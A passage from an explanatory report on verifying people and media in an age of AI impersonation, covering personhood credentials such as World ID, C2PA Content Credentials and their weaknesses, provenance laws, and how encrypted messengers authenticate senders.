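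Limits work best for things a computer can measure, such as an amount of money or a date, and speech is harder to restrict. Anna can let her agent confirm appointments and forbid it to make payments, but an attacker who controls the agent could still have it write to her father, in her style and with a valid delegation, and ask him to make the payment. His app could label the message as coming from her agent, but he would have to know to call her when a message with that label asks for money. The limits also fail if the agent can use Anna's own key, so signing with that key should require a check the agent can't pass, such as her fingerprint, and a screen that shows her exactly what she is about to sign.

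## Personhood credentials: proving you are a person without saying which

One person can have any number of signing keys. Anna can make a separate key for each of her AI agents, and a scammer can make ten thousand, open a social media account with each and have software post from them. All the signatures would be valid, and readers would see what looked like ten thousand people agreeing.

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for the idea in *Personhood credentials*. They expected AI to make invented people more convincing and cheaper to run. In 2017, even crude bots sent a US regulator nearly 18 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules.

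### One credential per person, and a different name everywhere

The proposal has two requirements. First, an issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each person at most one credential, and limits theft and resale by making credentials expire or periodically checking that the original holder still has them. Second, Anna has a different pseudonym on each online service, and neither the services nor the issuer can connect her pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

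The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody depends on a single one. They accept that one person may then open three accounts on a service that recognizes three issuers, which is still far fewer than a bot operator needs.

To enforce the limit, an issuer must know whether it has already enrolled someone. It can check a document that each person has only one of, such as a tax ID, or compare a fingerprint or iris with those it has on file. It can also rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers, as in a web of trust, but someone with two separate circles of friends could collect two credentials. The proposal assumes that AI cannot appear in person or break the cryptography, and the second assumption looks less safe than it did in 2024.

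### Building one, step by step

Adler and colleagues sketch a design in which the issuer publishes a list of valid public keys. The elliptic-curve arithmetic behind Ed25519 signatures is enough to build a simple version. As before, B is a fixed public point on the curve.

1. Anna takes her passport to the issuer's office. A clerk compares her face with the photo and checks that nobody has used this passport to enrol before.
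2. Her phone picks a secret random number s and gives the issuer the public key P = sB. The issuer adds P to its public list and marks the passport as used. It has no need to record which key belongs to which passport.
3. Later she joins a discussion forum. Her phone hashes the forum's name into another point on the curve, V, and calculates her pseudonym there, N = sV.
4. The phone sends N with a zero-knowledge proof that the secret number behind N is also behind one of the keys on the issuer's list. The proof doesn't reveal which key.
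5. The forum checks the proof and searches its records for N. If N is new, Anna gets an account. If N is already there, she is signing up a second time, perhaps after a ban.

The pseudonym depends only on s and the forum's name, so it is always the same. To get a second pseudonym on the forum, Anna would need another secret number on the list, and the issuer won't add one. On a dating site whose name hashes to the point D, her pseudonym would be sD. Nobody who lacks s, including the issuer, which has seen sB, can feasibly tell that sV and sD belong to the same person. Her phone must take the forum's name from its real web address, as it does with passkeys. Otherwise a dishonest site could ask for the pseudonym she uses elsewhere and recognize her.

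To build the proof in step 4, Anna's phone uses a forger's shortcut that ordinary signatures have to block. For every key on the list except her own, it picks S and h first and then solves S·B = R + h·A for R. All the h values, including the one for Anna's key, must add up to the hash of the R values, the pseudonym and a random number from the forum. This fixes the h for Anna's key after its R is already settled, so only someone who knows s can find an S that fits. A second equation, with V in place of B and N in place of the public key, ties the pseudonym to the same s. The forum can check every equation and the total, but the faked entries look exactly like the genuine one.

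This simple proof needs 64 bytes for each key on the list, so with 18 million keys it would exceed a gigabyte. Large systems use more complicated proofs that stay small however many people enrol.

This design makes it hard to replace a credential when someone loses their phone. If the issuer never recorded which key was Anna's, it doesn't know which one to cancel, and she could keep the old credential while claiming a new one. If it did record the key, it holds more information about her. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials expire after a short time and everyone renew them. But a replacement with a new secret number gives Anna new pseudonyms, so she could rejoin a forum that had banned her.

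### Why this doesn't stop someone posing as Anna

When Anna signs a message with a key that Ben already knows, he learns that it came from her key. A personhood credential deliberately hides who its holder is. It shows the forum that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account there, but a scammer can also meet those conditions. The man who phoned Deborah Del Mastro was a real person and could have had a genuine credential.

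Adler and colleagues give the example of a company that makes video avatars, which couldn't use a personhood credential to check whether a customer was copying their own face or someone else's. The credential would help only after the company had caught an impostor, by preventing him from coming back under a new account. They expect this to deter some people from trying.

The difference is clearest when people rent out their credentials. Suppose a service allows one account per credential, and people are willing to rent theirs out for $30. A rental price of 50 cents serves as a comparison.

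| What the attacker wants | Credentials needed | Cost at $30 each | Cost at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million invented people | 1,000,000 | $30 million | $500,000 |
| One account posing as Anna's sister | 1 | $30 | $0.50 |

A bill of $30 million could deter someone planning to flood a website with fake accounts. He would also run short of credentials. To repeat the 18 million comments of 2017, he would need about as many as World ID, the largest system, has issued in total, and the price would rise long before he had them all. An impostor needs only one credential, and a scam that earned the $5,400 Del Mastro lost would pay for renting 180 more.

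### Combining a credential with a name

Anna can attach a personhood proof to a public key that carries her name. Her phone includes that key in the data it hashes in step 4, so nobody can copy the proof and attach it to a different key. A public directory of names could then require a proof with every entry and accept only one entry per person, which would prevent a single operator from registering a thousand entries under the name Anna Kowalska. An impostor could still register one, so Ben would need a certificate, or a fingerprint he has compared with Anna in person, to know which entry is hers.

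Combining a personhood credential with other signed information is more useful between strangers than between friends. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a credential to the signed record of a photo's origin, to show that a person was involved in making it without naming them. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) allows holders to prove optional extra facts, such as their age or institution. Proof that a caller was a real person who worked at Arup would have helped the Arup employee who joined a video call with deepfaked colleagues, though it wouldn't have shown which colleague was calling.

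A face check could come closer to identifying someone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design for World ID in which software matches the holder's face against an image and ties the result to the credential. If a video service ran this check on the picture that other participants see, an impostor using a deepfake of Arup's finance chief should fail, because he enrolled with his own face. The other participants would still have to recognize the finance chief themselves, and on a voice call they would have no face to compare.

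### World ID

World ID, formerly part of a project called Worldcoin, is by far the largest system of this kind. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, developed it. (Adler, Hitzig and a third coauthor worked at OpenAI when their paper appeared. It states that it doesn't endorse World ID.)

To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises. According to the company's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into an iris code and checks that the person has not enrolled before. It then encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. When an app later requires proof, the person scans a QR code with the phone.

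World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) reports that it had nearly 38 million users at the end of 2025, of whom 17,827,388 had verified at an Orb. More than half therefore had no proof of being a unique person. In October 2026 World released its identity app in more than 150 countries. The strongest form of proof still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

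Discord, Reddit and Tinder are among the services that can use World ID. In April, a press release from Eightco (2026), an investment company that owns 283 million of World's crypto tokens, also listed Zoom, Docusign and the login company Okta. World opened its Zoom product to all of Zoom's business customers on 18 October, and has offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) points out that some of the first companies to sign up, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's tokens, so their sign-ups are weak evidence of demand from outsiders. The day after the Zoom launch, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported on a set of tools for banks.

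Larkin and DiResta list Thailand, Kenya and the Philippines among countries that either disputed World's claim that it deletes biometric data or banned its system over privacy concerns. Colombia ordered World to close its operations there immediately and permanently. Adler and colleagues note that some earlier restrictions were later lifted.

### Smaller systems and government wallets

The other private systems are much smaller, as Larkin and DiResta's figures show.

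| System | How it tries to establish a unique person | People enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| World ID | Iris scan at an Orb | 17.8 million verified, end of 2025 |
| Humanity Protocol | Palm print, then palm veins | Over 8 million IDs claimed, just under 1 million verified |
| BrightID | Connections to other users, or a video call with a host | 32,447 on the largest app that uses it, February 2026 |
| Proof of Humanity | A public video and a voucher from a member | Just over 20,000 |

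Humanity Protocol presents itself as a way to keep bots out, but in a recording that leaked in June 2025, its founder, Terence Kwok, said that quite a lot of its IDs belonged to bots. Kwok later confirmed that just under a million were verifiably human. Proof of Humanity has a privacy problem because members have to post their faces publicly. An impostor could also submit a deepfake video.

Governments are well placed to issue personhood credentials because they already try to give each resident one identity. Adler and colleagues mention that British Columbia issues something similar. The EU's new digital wallets hold identity data that must be unique within each country. According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a European Commission paper accepts that proof of holding this data would be enough to show that a user is human.

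The wallets don't yet meet either of the two requirements. Anna's wallet can give a website a pseudonym, but she can delete it and get another, so the website can't limit her to one account. If she presents her identity data in the ordinary way, websites that cooperate can tell that she is the same person. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this and take under a second on a phone, but the EU's reference app doesn't have them turned on.

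Porcelli proposes an interim arrangement. Anna's wallet would deal with a single registered issuer, which would give her browser a fixed number of tokens. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing them (a blind signature), so it couldn't recognize them later. Her browser would spend one at each site she visits. But the limit would apply to each pseudonym, so until wallets stop people from making new ones, Anna could get more tokens by creating another pseudonym.

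### Renting and selling credentials

Trading in World's credentials began before the project launched its token. In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) relayed a Chinese outlet's report that people could buy them for as little as $30. World acknowledged the problem and promised measures against it. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported on 28 April that the crypto investigator ZachXBT had again described a black market in verified accounts. According to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, the screenshot he posted showed prices starting at 50 cents.

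An advertisement doesn't prove that the account works or that its owner was ever scanned by an Orb, so a working, Orb-verified account could cost much more than 50 cents. World gives people tokens for enrolling, and ZachXBT accuses it of using small rewards to recruit people in poor countries. Someone who enrolled for the money and doesn't use any services that accept World ID loses nothing by selling the account.

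Other systems have had the same problem. Idena, a blockchain project, asked its members to solve puzzles at the same moment so that one person could not solve them for several accounts. Porcelli notes that operators known as "puppeteers" rented members' keys anyway. A 2026 survey described in Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* found that one in four gig workers had rented or sold access to the accounts they work through, rising to nearly one in three among millennials and Gen Z.

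World can ask holders for a face check on their phones, which should stop a buyer who doesn't have the seller's face. The check does less to prevent renting, because the seller can look into the camera whenever the renter needs it. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms" that would do this in bulk, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs. They propose limiting the number of accounts per credential, which caps how much each person can sell. Porcelli's version of the limit discourages renting because sellers give up their own place on a site by letting someone else take it, but it won't deter people who had no plans to use the site.

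### What users think of them

There is little research on how ordinary people see personhood credentials. In the main study, *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly from the US and Europe, for an hour and a half each in October 2024. The participants watched a short video about the credentials, discussed six possible uses, including banking and social media, and sketched improvements. Before the video, 85% correctly answered a question about what the credentials were for, and afterwards all of them did.

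Most participants trusted governments most as issuers in all six settings, followed by nonprofit organizations. They generally preferred to enrol with a government ID, except for social media and AI chatbots. For chatbots, they liked phone numbers best and iris scans second. Phone numbers are familiar, but they wouldn't work very well because a bot operator can easily get many of them.

Participants disagreed sharply about the state's role. One wanted any private issuer to work under government supervision. Another refused to use a government credential for social media, seeing it as extra surveillance. Some saw personal benefits, including a woman who earned money from online surveys and suspected that bots were taking her places, and a gamer tired of playing against bots. Five participants suggested regular biometric checks or random re-authentication to prevent people from selling or sharing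 credentials.

The sample was favorable for a new technology. About 61% of participants were between 25 and 34, 65% had a technology background, and nobody was over 54. They were also judging an idea rather than using a product, so the study can't show how many people would enrol or what they would do after losing a phone.

### Objections and replies

Issuers would gain a lot of power. If services begin to require credentials, a hostile government could silence critics by refusing to give them any, and an issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. One of Ide and Sharma's participants worried that a small group would hold everyone's information and "have the power that can be abused later." Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, which would store as little as possible and be inspected by outside auditors. With several issuers, someone rejected by one could turn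 to another. But invented people would be harder to prevent, because a service is only as well protected as the least honest issuer it accepts. In Porcelli's design, a dishonest issuer could let machines into every site that trusts it until somebody noticed and removed it.

Biometrics draw the most opposition, because Anna can replace a stolen key but not her irises. Adler and colleagues answer that issuers could use existing documents instead. World says it deletes the photographs. One participant in Ide and Sharma's study guessed that the company must still keep some data if it can recognize a person later. The reasoning is sound, because an issuer can't detect a second visit without storing something derived from the first. Encryption can limit what anyone learns from that data, but an ordinary person can't verify that an Orb does what its makers describe.

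A system based on documents excludes people who have none, and one based on Orbs excludes people who live far from an Orb. The participant who suspected that World keeps some data lived on the US West Coast and considered the trip to an Orb impractical. Disability can be a barrier too. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) uses interviews with 13 blind and low-vision people to describe the obstacles they already face when government services check their identity. Adler and colleagues argue that an optional credential could bring in some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions. That depends on the credential staying optional. Even then, they concede, readers may start to discount anyone who speaks without one, including people with good reasons to stay unverified.

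The last objection is that people will lend their credentials to AI. Anna's agent can use her credential to open an account and then write everything that appears there, and the forum can't tell. Porcelli treats this as a feature, as long as the agent stays within her quota. Adler and colleagues want agents to be able to show that a real person answers for them, without naming the person. World released AgentKit, a toolkit for this, in April. With such proof, a website could limit each person to a few agents and ban the owner of one that misbehaves.

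A verified account doesn't guarantee a human author. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who hands his one verified dating profile to an AI agent and has it run a romance scam. They reply that he can run only one such profile instead of hundreds. This helps the dating site, which has fewer fakes to find, but not the person reading his messages.

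## Content Credentials: signatures attached to photos, video and text

A personhood credential can show that a real person runs an account, but not where the account's photos and videos came from. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits that travel inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the format. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition drew on an Adobe project and a joint BBC and Microsoft project. Google, Meta and Amazon also take part.

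The signature on a photo normally belongs to a phone, a camera or a program. If Anna wants to attach her own name to a picture, she needs a separate mechanism.

### How a photo gets its record

Suppose a flood damages Anna's house, and she photographs it with a Pixel 10, a Google phone that signs the pictures it takes.

1. The camera app writes a set of statements about the photo, called assertions. They record, for example, that a camera captured it and at what time.
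2. The app calculates a hash of the file and adds it as another assertion. It skips the part of the file where the record will go, because a record can't contain its own hash.
3. It hashes every assertion and lists the hashes in a short document called the claim.
4. The phone signs the claim and attaches a certificate for the matching public key. It can also attach a signed timestamp.
5. The app packs the assertions, claim, signature and certificate into a bundle called a manifest and stores it inside the photo file.

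If a forger changes one pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the assertion. If he updates the assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if he updates the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

Ben can check the photo with a free tool such as Verify, a website run by the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative. The tool recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. It then shows Ben which company's product signed the file, when it was signed, and what edits the record lists. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, presents these statements as signals that help people judge a file. They don't prove that the picture is truthful. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid manifest can credit a human author even though the pixels carry an AI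 company's watermark.

Kaptur's *Content Provenance Grows Up* reports that developers once needed to do little more than email in a certificate to get onto the trust list. Since 2026, only signatures from products that have passed the coalition's conformance program count as trusted. C2PA (2025) describes a second list for the authorities that issue timestamps.

### From phone to editor to social network

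Anna crops the photo in Photoshop and brightens it, so the phone's hash no longer matches. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* notes that photojournalists routinely make such edits without misleading anyone. Photoshop therefore writes a second manifest, which lists the edits, contains a hash of the new file and includes the phone's manifest. Photoshop signs it with a key that Adobe controls. Ben can still confirm that a Pixel signed the first manifest, but he has to trust that Photoshop checked the original photo and listed the edits correctly.

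Anna then posts the picture. Most social networks compress a photo and save a new copy, which usually removes the manifest. C2PA states that the format does not prevent somebody from removing a manifest completely.

| Where the photo is | Signed record | What Ben can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh from the phone | The phone's manifest | A Pixel signed exactly this file |
| After Photoshop | Photoshop's manifest, with the phone's inside | Adobe's software signed this file and listed the Pixel photo as its source |
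| Sent as an email attachment | Both manifests, intact | The same as after Photoshop |
| On a typical social network | Usually none | The network's own label, if there is one |
| In a screenshot | None | Nothing |

An impostor can also replay a genuine photo, just like any other signed message. If he emails Anna's original file to her friends from a look-alike address and asks for money, the photo will pass every check, because the signature doesn't cover the email.

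### Whether platforms keep and show the record

Journalists and researchers have mostly tested platforms with AI-generated files, whose makers attach credentials to warn viewers. In late 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, none kept the credentials intact, and only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open.

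Two larger audits followed in 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March test of more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools in September and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | AI content labeled, Indicator, March | AI content labeled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September |
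|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The audits used different tools and files, so Instagram's improvement may be smaller than it looks. Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test carried some machine-readable signal, which the platforms often missed. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA data, yet neither labeled the files from OpenAI, which contained it. In the March test, Pinterest recognized OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. (IPTC sets technical standards for the news industry.)

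Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which signals remained. The platforms had removed most of the original signals. The main exceptions were those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still detect. TikTok consistently added a C2PA record of its own label, and some of the YouTube downloads contained C2PA data.

Labels were rarer on the material where they matter most. In a sample of posts found through search terms such as "war" and "trump", only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified had a label from the platform. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

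Anna, by contrast, wants viewers to see that her photo is real. Since 2024, YouTube has offered a "captured with a camera" notice for videos from supported devices, which appears in the expanded description (PetaPixel, *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*, 2024). LinkedIn shows an icon on pictures with credentials, and clicking it opens a summary. Neither audit tested whether a platform would preserve a person's name.

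Few pictures carry Content Credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in a July 2026 web crawl carried a manifest. When credentials are this rare, their absence from a photo of Anna is no reason to suspect it.

### Cameras and phones that sign

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), also lists the Pixel 10, Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and Nikon's Z6 III. Sony supports several models, but its *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists a signing license at $24.99 a year, for still images only. Photographers can also get shareable web pages confirming how they took a picture, one a month for free or 30 a month for $7.99. The page can include the photographer's details, and the camera records information that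 helps show it photographed a real scene and not a flat screen.

Apple has chosen a different format. In its Reference Image mode, which arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro in September, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before any software can touch them. Apple (2026) criticizes C2PA for attaching its records after capture, which means a failure at any point in the editing chain can go unnoticed. If the user chooses to develop the picture, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result. One timestamp from before the shot and one from after it show roughly when the user took the picture.

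InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) collects objections from developers. Someone could photograph a screen that shows a fake, and the resulting photo would carry a valid signature. The photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Because every image carries the same Apple signature, it can show that an iPhone took the picture but not who was using the phone.

### The Nikon case and other weaknesses

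Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III in August 2025. Soon afterwards, Adam Horshack showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image through a feature that combines several exposures into one picture. He didn't need to steal a key or break the cryptography. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* reports that Nikon had not restored the service by early 2026.

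Revoking the certificates should have exposed the forgery to anyone who checked it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested this months later in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature on Horshack's image as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The standard makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, because when Ben's software asks an authority about a certificate, the authority learns which certificate he is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the software could instead download the whole list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the standard forbids this.

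They also found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a file without breaking its signature, which matters if the date of a photo is in dispute. Some records stop validating when certificates expire. A picture that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot program passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The researchers and the industry disagree about how much the conformance program helps. Kaptur's account of an IPTC conference describes strict requirements for how products handle keys and what they sign. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and that nobody examines the source code. Adobe's tool accepted a revoked certificate, which gives their criticism some support. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of their proposals,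 but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

The device is a more fundamental weakness. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August, includes an AI-made image that validated as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds the conformance program's highest security rating.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, conclude that a conventional offline camera can't support high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to build secure areas into the hardware. They also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make real material look fake. Someone who wants to discredit Anna's flood photo could run it through an AI editor that changes a few pixels and attaches a valid record of AI editing. A platform that shows only an "AI" label would then mislead viewers about a photo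 that is almost entirely genuine. The researchers recommend that checking tools show which parts of the picture were edited.

### Signing as a person

C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the standard has focused on devices and programs since version 2.0. A manifest separates "created" assertions, which the signing product makes, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. If Anna types her name into a program that records it as gathered, the program's signature doesn't confirm that the name is correct.

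For people and organizations, the coalition recommends *Identity Assertion*, a specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) that adds an identity assertion to the manifest. This assertion contains a list of hashes that point to other assertions about the file, plus a separate signature over that list by the holder of an identity credential. A photo can therefore carry one signature from Photoshop and another that names Anna, and Ben can judge them separately.

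There are two ways to make the second signature, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions*. A newspaper or other large organization can sign with its own certificate. An individual normally goes through an identity aggregator, a company that collects evidence about who someone is:

1. Anna proves to the aggregator that she controls, for example, a website or a social media account, or shows it an official ID.
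2. When she signs a photo, her program sends the aggregator the list of hashes.
3. The aggregator signs a credential that combines the list with the evidence about Anna.
4. The program puts the credential into the manifest.

As with keyless signing, Anna has no key to look after, but a dishonest or hacked aggregator could sign as her.

Adobe opened a free service of this kind, the Content Authenticity app, to the public in April 2025. It can take a creator's name from LinkedIn, whose identity check normally involves a government ID, and can link social media accounts. An ordinary creator therefore mainly needs to spend time passing LinkedIn's check. Linking only an Instagram account proves much less, since anybody can open one under Anna's name.

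Ben's software also has to know which aggregators to trust. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns developers that anyone can create an issuer and have it vouch for any identity. An impostor could therefore present a validly signed claim to be Anna. For this reason, the initiative's software treats every issuer as untrusted unless it appears on an approved list.

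A verified name doesn't show what role Anna had in making a file, either. Yakoa (2025), a copyright protection company, objects that creators certify that role themselves. An impostor verified under his own name could claim to have taken Anna's photo, but he couldn't easily pose as her, which is what she needs protection from here.

Organizations that people already know could gain the most from named signatures. The British government is trying them on some of its material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, published in October. A mayor's office could do the same with its videos. That would help a journalist who checks the original file, but most constituents would see a copy from which a platform had removed the record.

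### Getting a stripped record back

As one remedy, Anna's editing software can store a copy of the manifest online when she exports her photo, and put the copy's identification number into the pixels as an invisible watermark. If a social network strips the manifest, Ben's software can read the number and fetch the stored copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues for using both, because a watermark can survive a screenshot, which a manifest often doesn't, but holds much less information.

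The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues offers some support. The signals that survived uploading were the ones OpenAI's and Google's tools could read, and Google's tool looks for a watermark in the content.

But a watermark is weaker evidence than a hash. The network has compressed the photo, so the stored hash won't match, and Ben's software can only judge whether the two pictures look alike. An attacker may be able to make a different picture lead to Anna's record. Young and colleagues also cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image or sound. They still consider a securely signed manifest, recovered through a watermark, good enough for high-confidence results under defined conditions.

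A fingerprint does not change the picture. The software calculates a "soft" hash, which stays the same or nearly so after small edits, and searches a database for a match. Unrelated pictures can have similar soft hashes, and an attacker can create a match on purpose. Young and colleagues therefore recommend fingerprints only for investigators who can compare the pictures by eye.

### Signatures that survive cropping

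Ordinary signatures fail after any edit, but the signer can plan for some edits in advance. Suppose the phone divides Anna's photo into 100 tiles, hashes each one and signs the list of 100 hashes. If she later crops away 40 tiles, she sends Ben the remaining 60 and the hashes of the missing 40. He hashes his 60 tiles, rebuilds the full list and checks the phone's signature. He can confirm that the visible part is original without seeing the rest. The check fails if any remaining tile changes, and a social network's compression changes nearly all of them.

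Zero-knowledge proofs can handle more kinds of edit. Anna's computer proves that it holds an original photo with a valid signature, and that a specific crop and a specific change in brightness turn it into the picture Ben sees. The proof reveals nothing about the part she cut out. Ben can check the proof mathematically, so he doesn't have to trust Photoshop's list of edits. Dan Boneh's group at Stanford built such a system, VerITAS, for photos of about 30 megapixels. However, making the proof takes far more computing than signing. If a network compresses the picture afterwards, it has to prove that step as well.

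### Signing plain text

It is harder to attach a lasting signature to text than to a photo. PGP has signed plain text since the 1990s by putting marker lines around the message and a block of characters below it. This looks ugly, and the signature can fail if a program changes a line break or a quotation mark.

Young and colleagues note that Content Credentials cover text only in formats that can hold extra data, such as PDF and Office files. Anna could sign a letter as a PDF, but not a text message or a social media post. More recent work on the standard describes a way to store a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, one for each byte. A manifest with its certificates can run to thousands of bytes, so a two-line post would carry thousands of hidden characters. Any app that cleans up pasted text would delete them, and a screenshot would not capture them.

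### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden record of AI origin in the images, video and audio their systems produce, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The act doesn't cover text, according to the National Law Review.

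The law's next stage, which starts on 1 January 2027, could matter more to Anna. Platforms with more than two million monthly users must then look for standard provenance data and show users whether the content came from an AI system or a capture device. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that platforms must let people inspect the data instead of removing it. If platforms comply, the record on her photo should survive uploading, when it usually disappears. The law concerns the device or AI system behind a file, so it doesn't require platforms to display her name.

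From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in California must also be able to embed a hidden record. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, states that manufacturers must enable this by default and that each violation carries a $5,000 penalty.

Since August, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended this week. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. The Digital Services Act, which covers platforms, lists deepfake labels as one way to reduce risk but doesn't require them.

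None of these rules requires a person to sign anything, and a scammer can use software that doesn't comply with any of them. Young and colleagues add that California asks for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which they consider technically infeasible. They also fear that platforms will display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit, next to signed records.

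### When a signed file identifies the photographer

Anna wants her friends to know that the flood photo is hers, but someone filming police violence may need viewers to believe the video without learning who made it. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS recalls that the group began building verification tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes the format as a source of detailed, shareable data about media and their creators.

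A signed file can expose its maker even if it contains no name. If a camera signs everything with the same certificate, anyone can match an anonymous protest photo with the holiday pictures that its owner posted under her own name. The Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each photo. Apple puts the same signature on everyone's pictures and can revoke a fraudulent image without revealing who took it. Gregory credits Apple with keeping trust in an image separate from the photographer's identity.

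Location is harder to handle because it can be useful evidence but also dangerous to reveal. C2PA lets a later editor redact an assertion. The phone's signature covers only a hash of each assertion, so an editor can delete the one with the location, note the deletion in a new manifest and leave the old signature valid. Somebody could still try to guess the location by hashing likely places until one matched, so C2PA lets software mix random data into an assertion before hashing it.

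The Pixel 10 Pro takes the simpler approach of leaving the location outside the signed part of the file. Its owner can delete the coordinates without breaking the signature, but anyone else can replace them. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a Pixel photo, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning. They would prefer a design that uses additional signatures to make the location both removable and protected.

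A photographer can also leave out the identity assertion or sign under a pseudonym. An aggregator could confirm that a picture came from the owner of a well-known anonymous account without revealing the owner's legal name. This lets an activist build a reputation that impostors can't easily exploit. But the aggregator may know who she is, and a court or a hacker could get that information from it.

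The tools for recovering lost manifests create a further risk. If an activist deletes the manifest before she posts a picture, the watermark may still be in the pixels. Anyone who can read it could retrieve a stored copy of the manifest, including whatever she was trying to remove.

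## Calls and private messages from people you know

A photo usually loses its signed record when Anna posts it on a social network. Private chats avoid this problem because the same app runs at both ends. Signal, Apple's iMessage and WhatsApp, which has more than three billion users, check the origin of every message, and their users never handle a key. Impostors therefore rarely attack the keys and instead open their own accounts or take over somebody else's.

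### How a messenger checks who sent a message

When Anna installs Signal, her phone generates several key pairs. It keeps the secret halves and sends the public halves to Signal's server, which acts as a directory (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). When Ben starts a chat with Anna, his phone fetches her public keys from that directory.

The two phones then use elliptic-curve arithmetic to agree on a secret. If Anna's secret number is a and Ben's is b, their public keys are aB and bB, where B is the fixed public point. Anna's phone calculates a(bB) and Ben's calculates b(aB). Both arrive at the same point, abB, which nobody can feasibly work out from the public keys alone. The real apps combine several such calculations, some with one-time keys, but they always include Anna's long-term key, so a stranger who claims to be Anna ends up with a different secret.

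The phones use this secret to derive a new key for each message. Anna's phone hashes the message together with its key to get a short tag, called a message authentication code, and Ben's phone repeats the calculation. If the tags match, the message came from one of the two phones that have the key, and Ben knows that he didn't write it. The tag isn't a digital signature, because Ben could have made it too.

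### When a key changes

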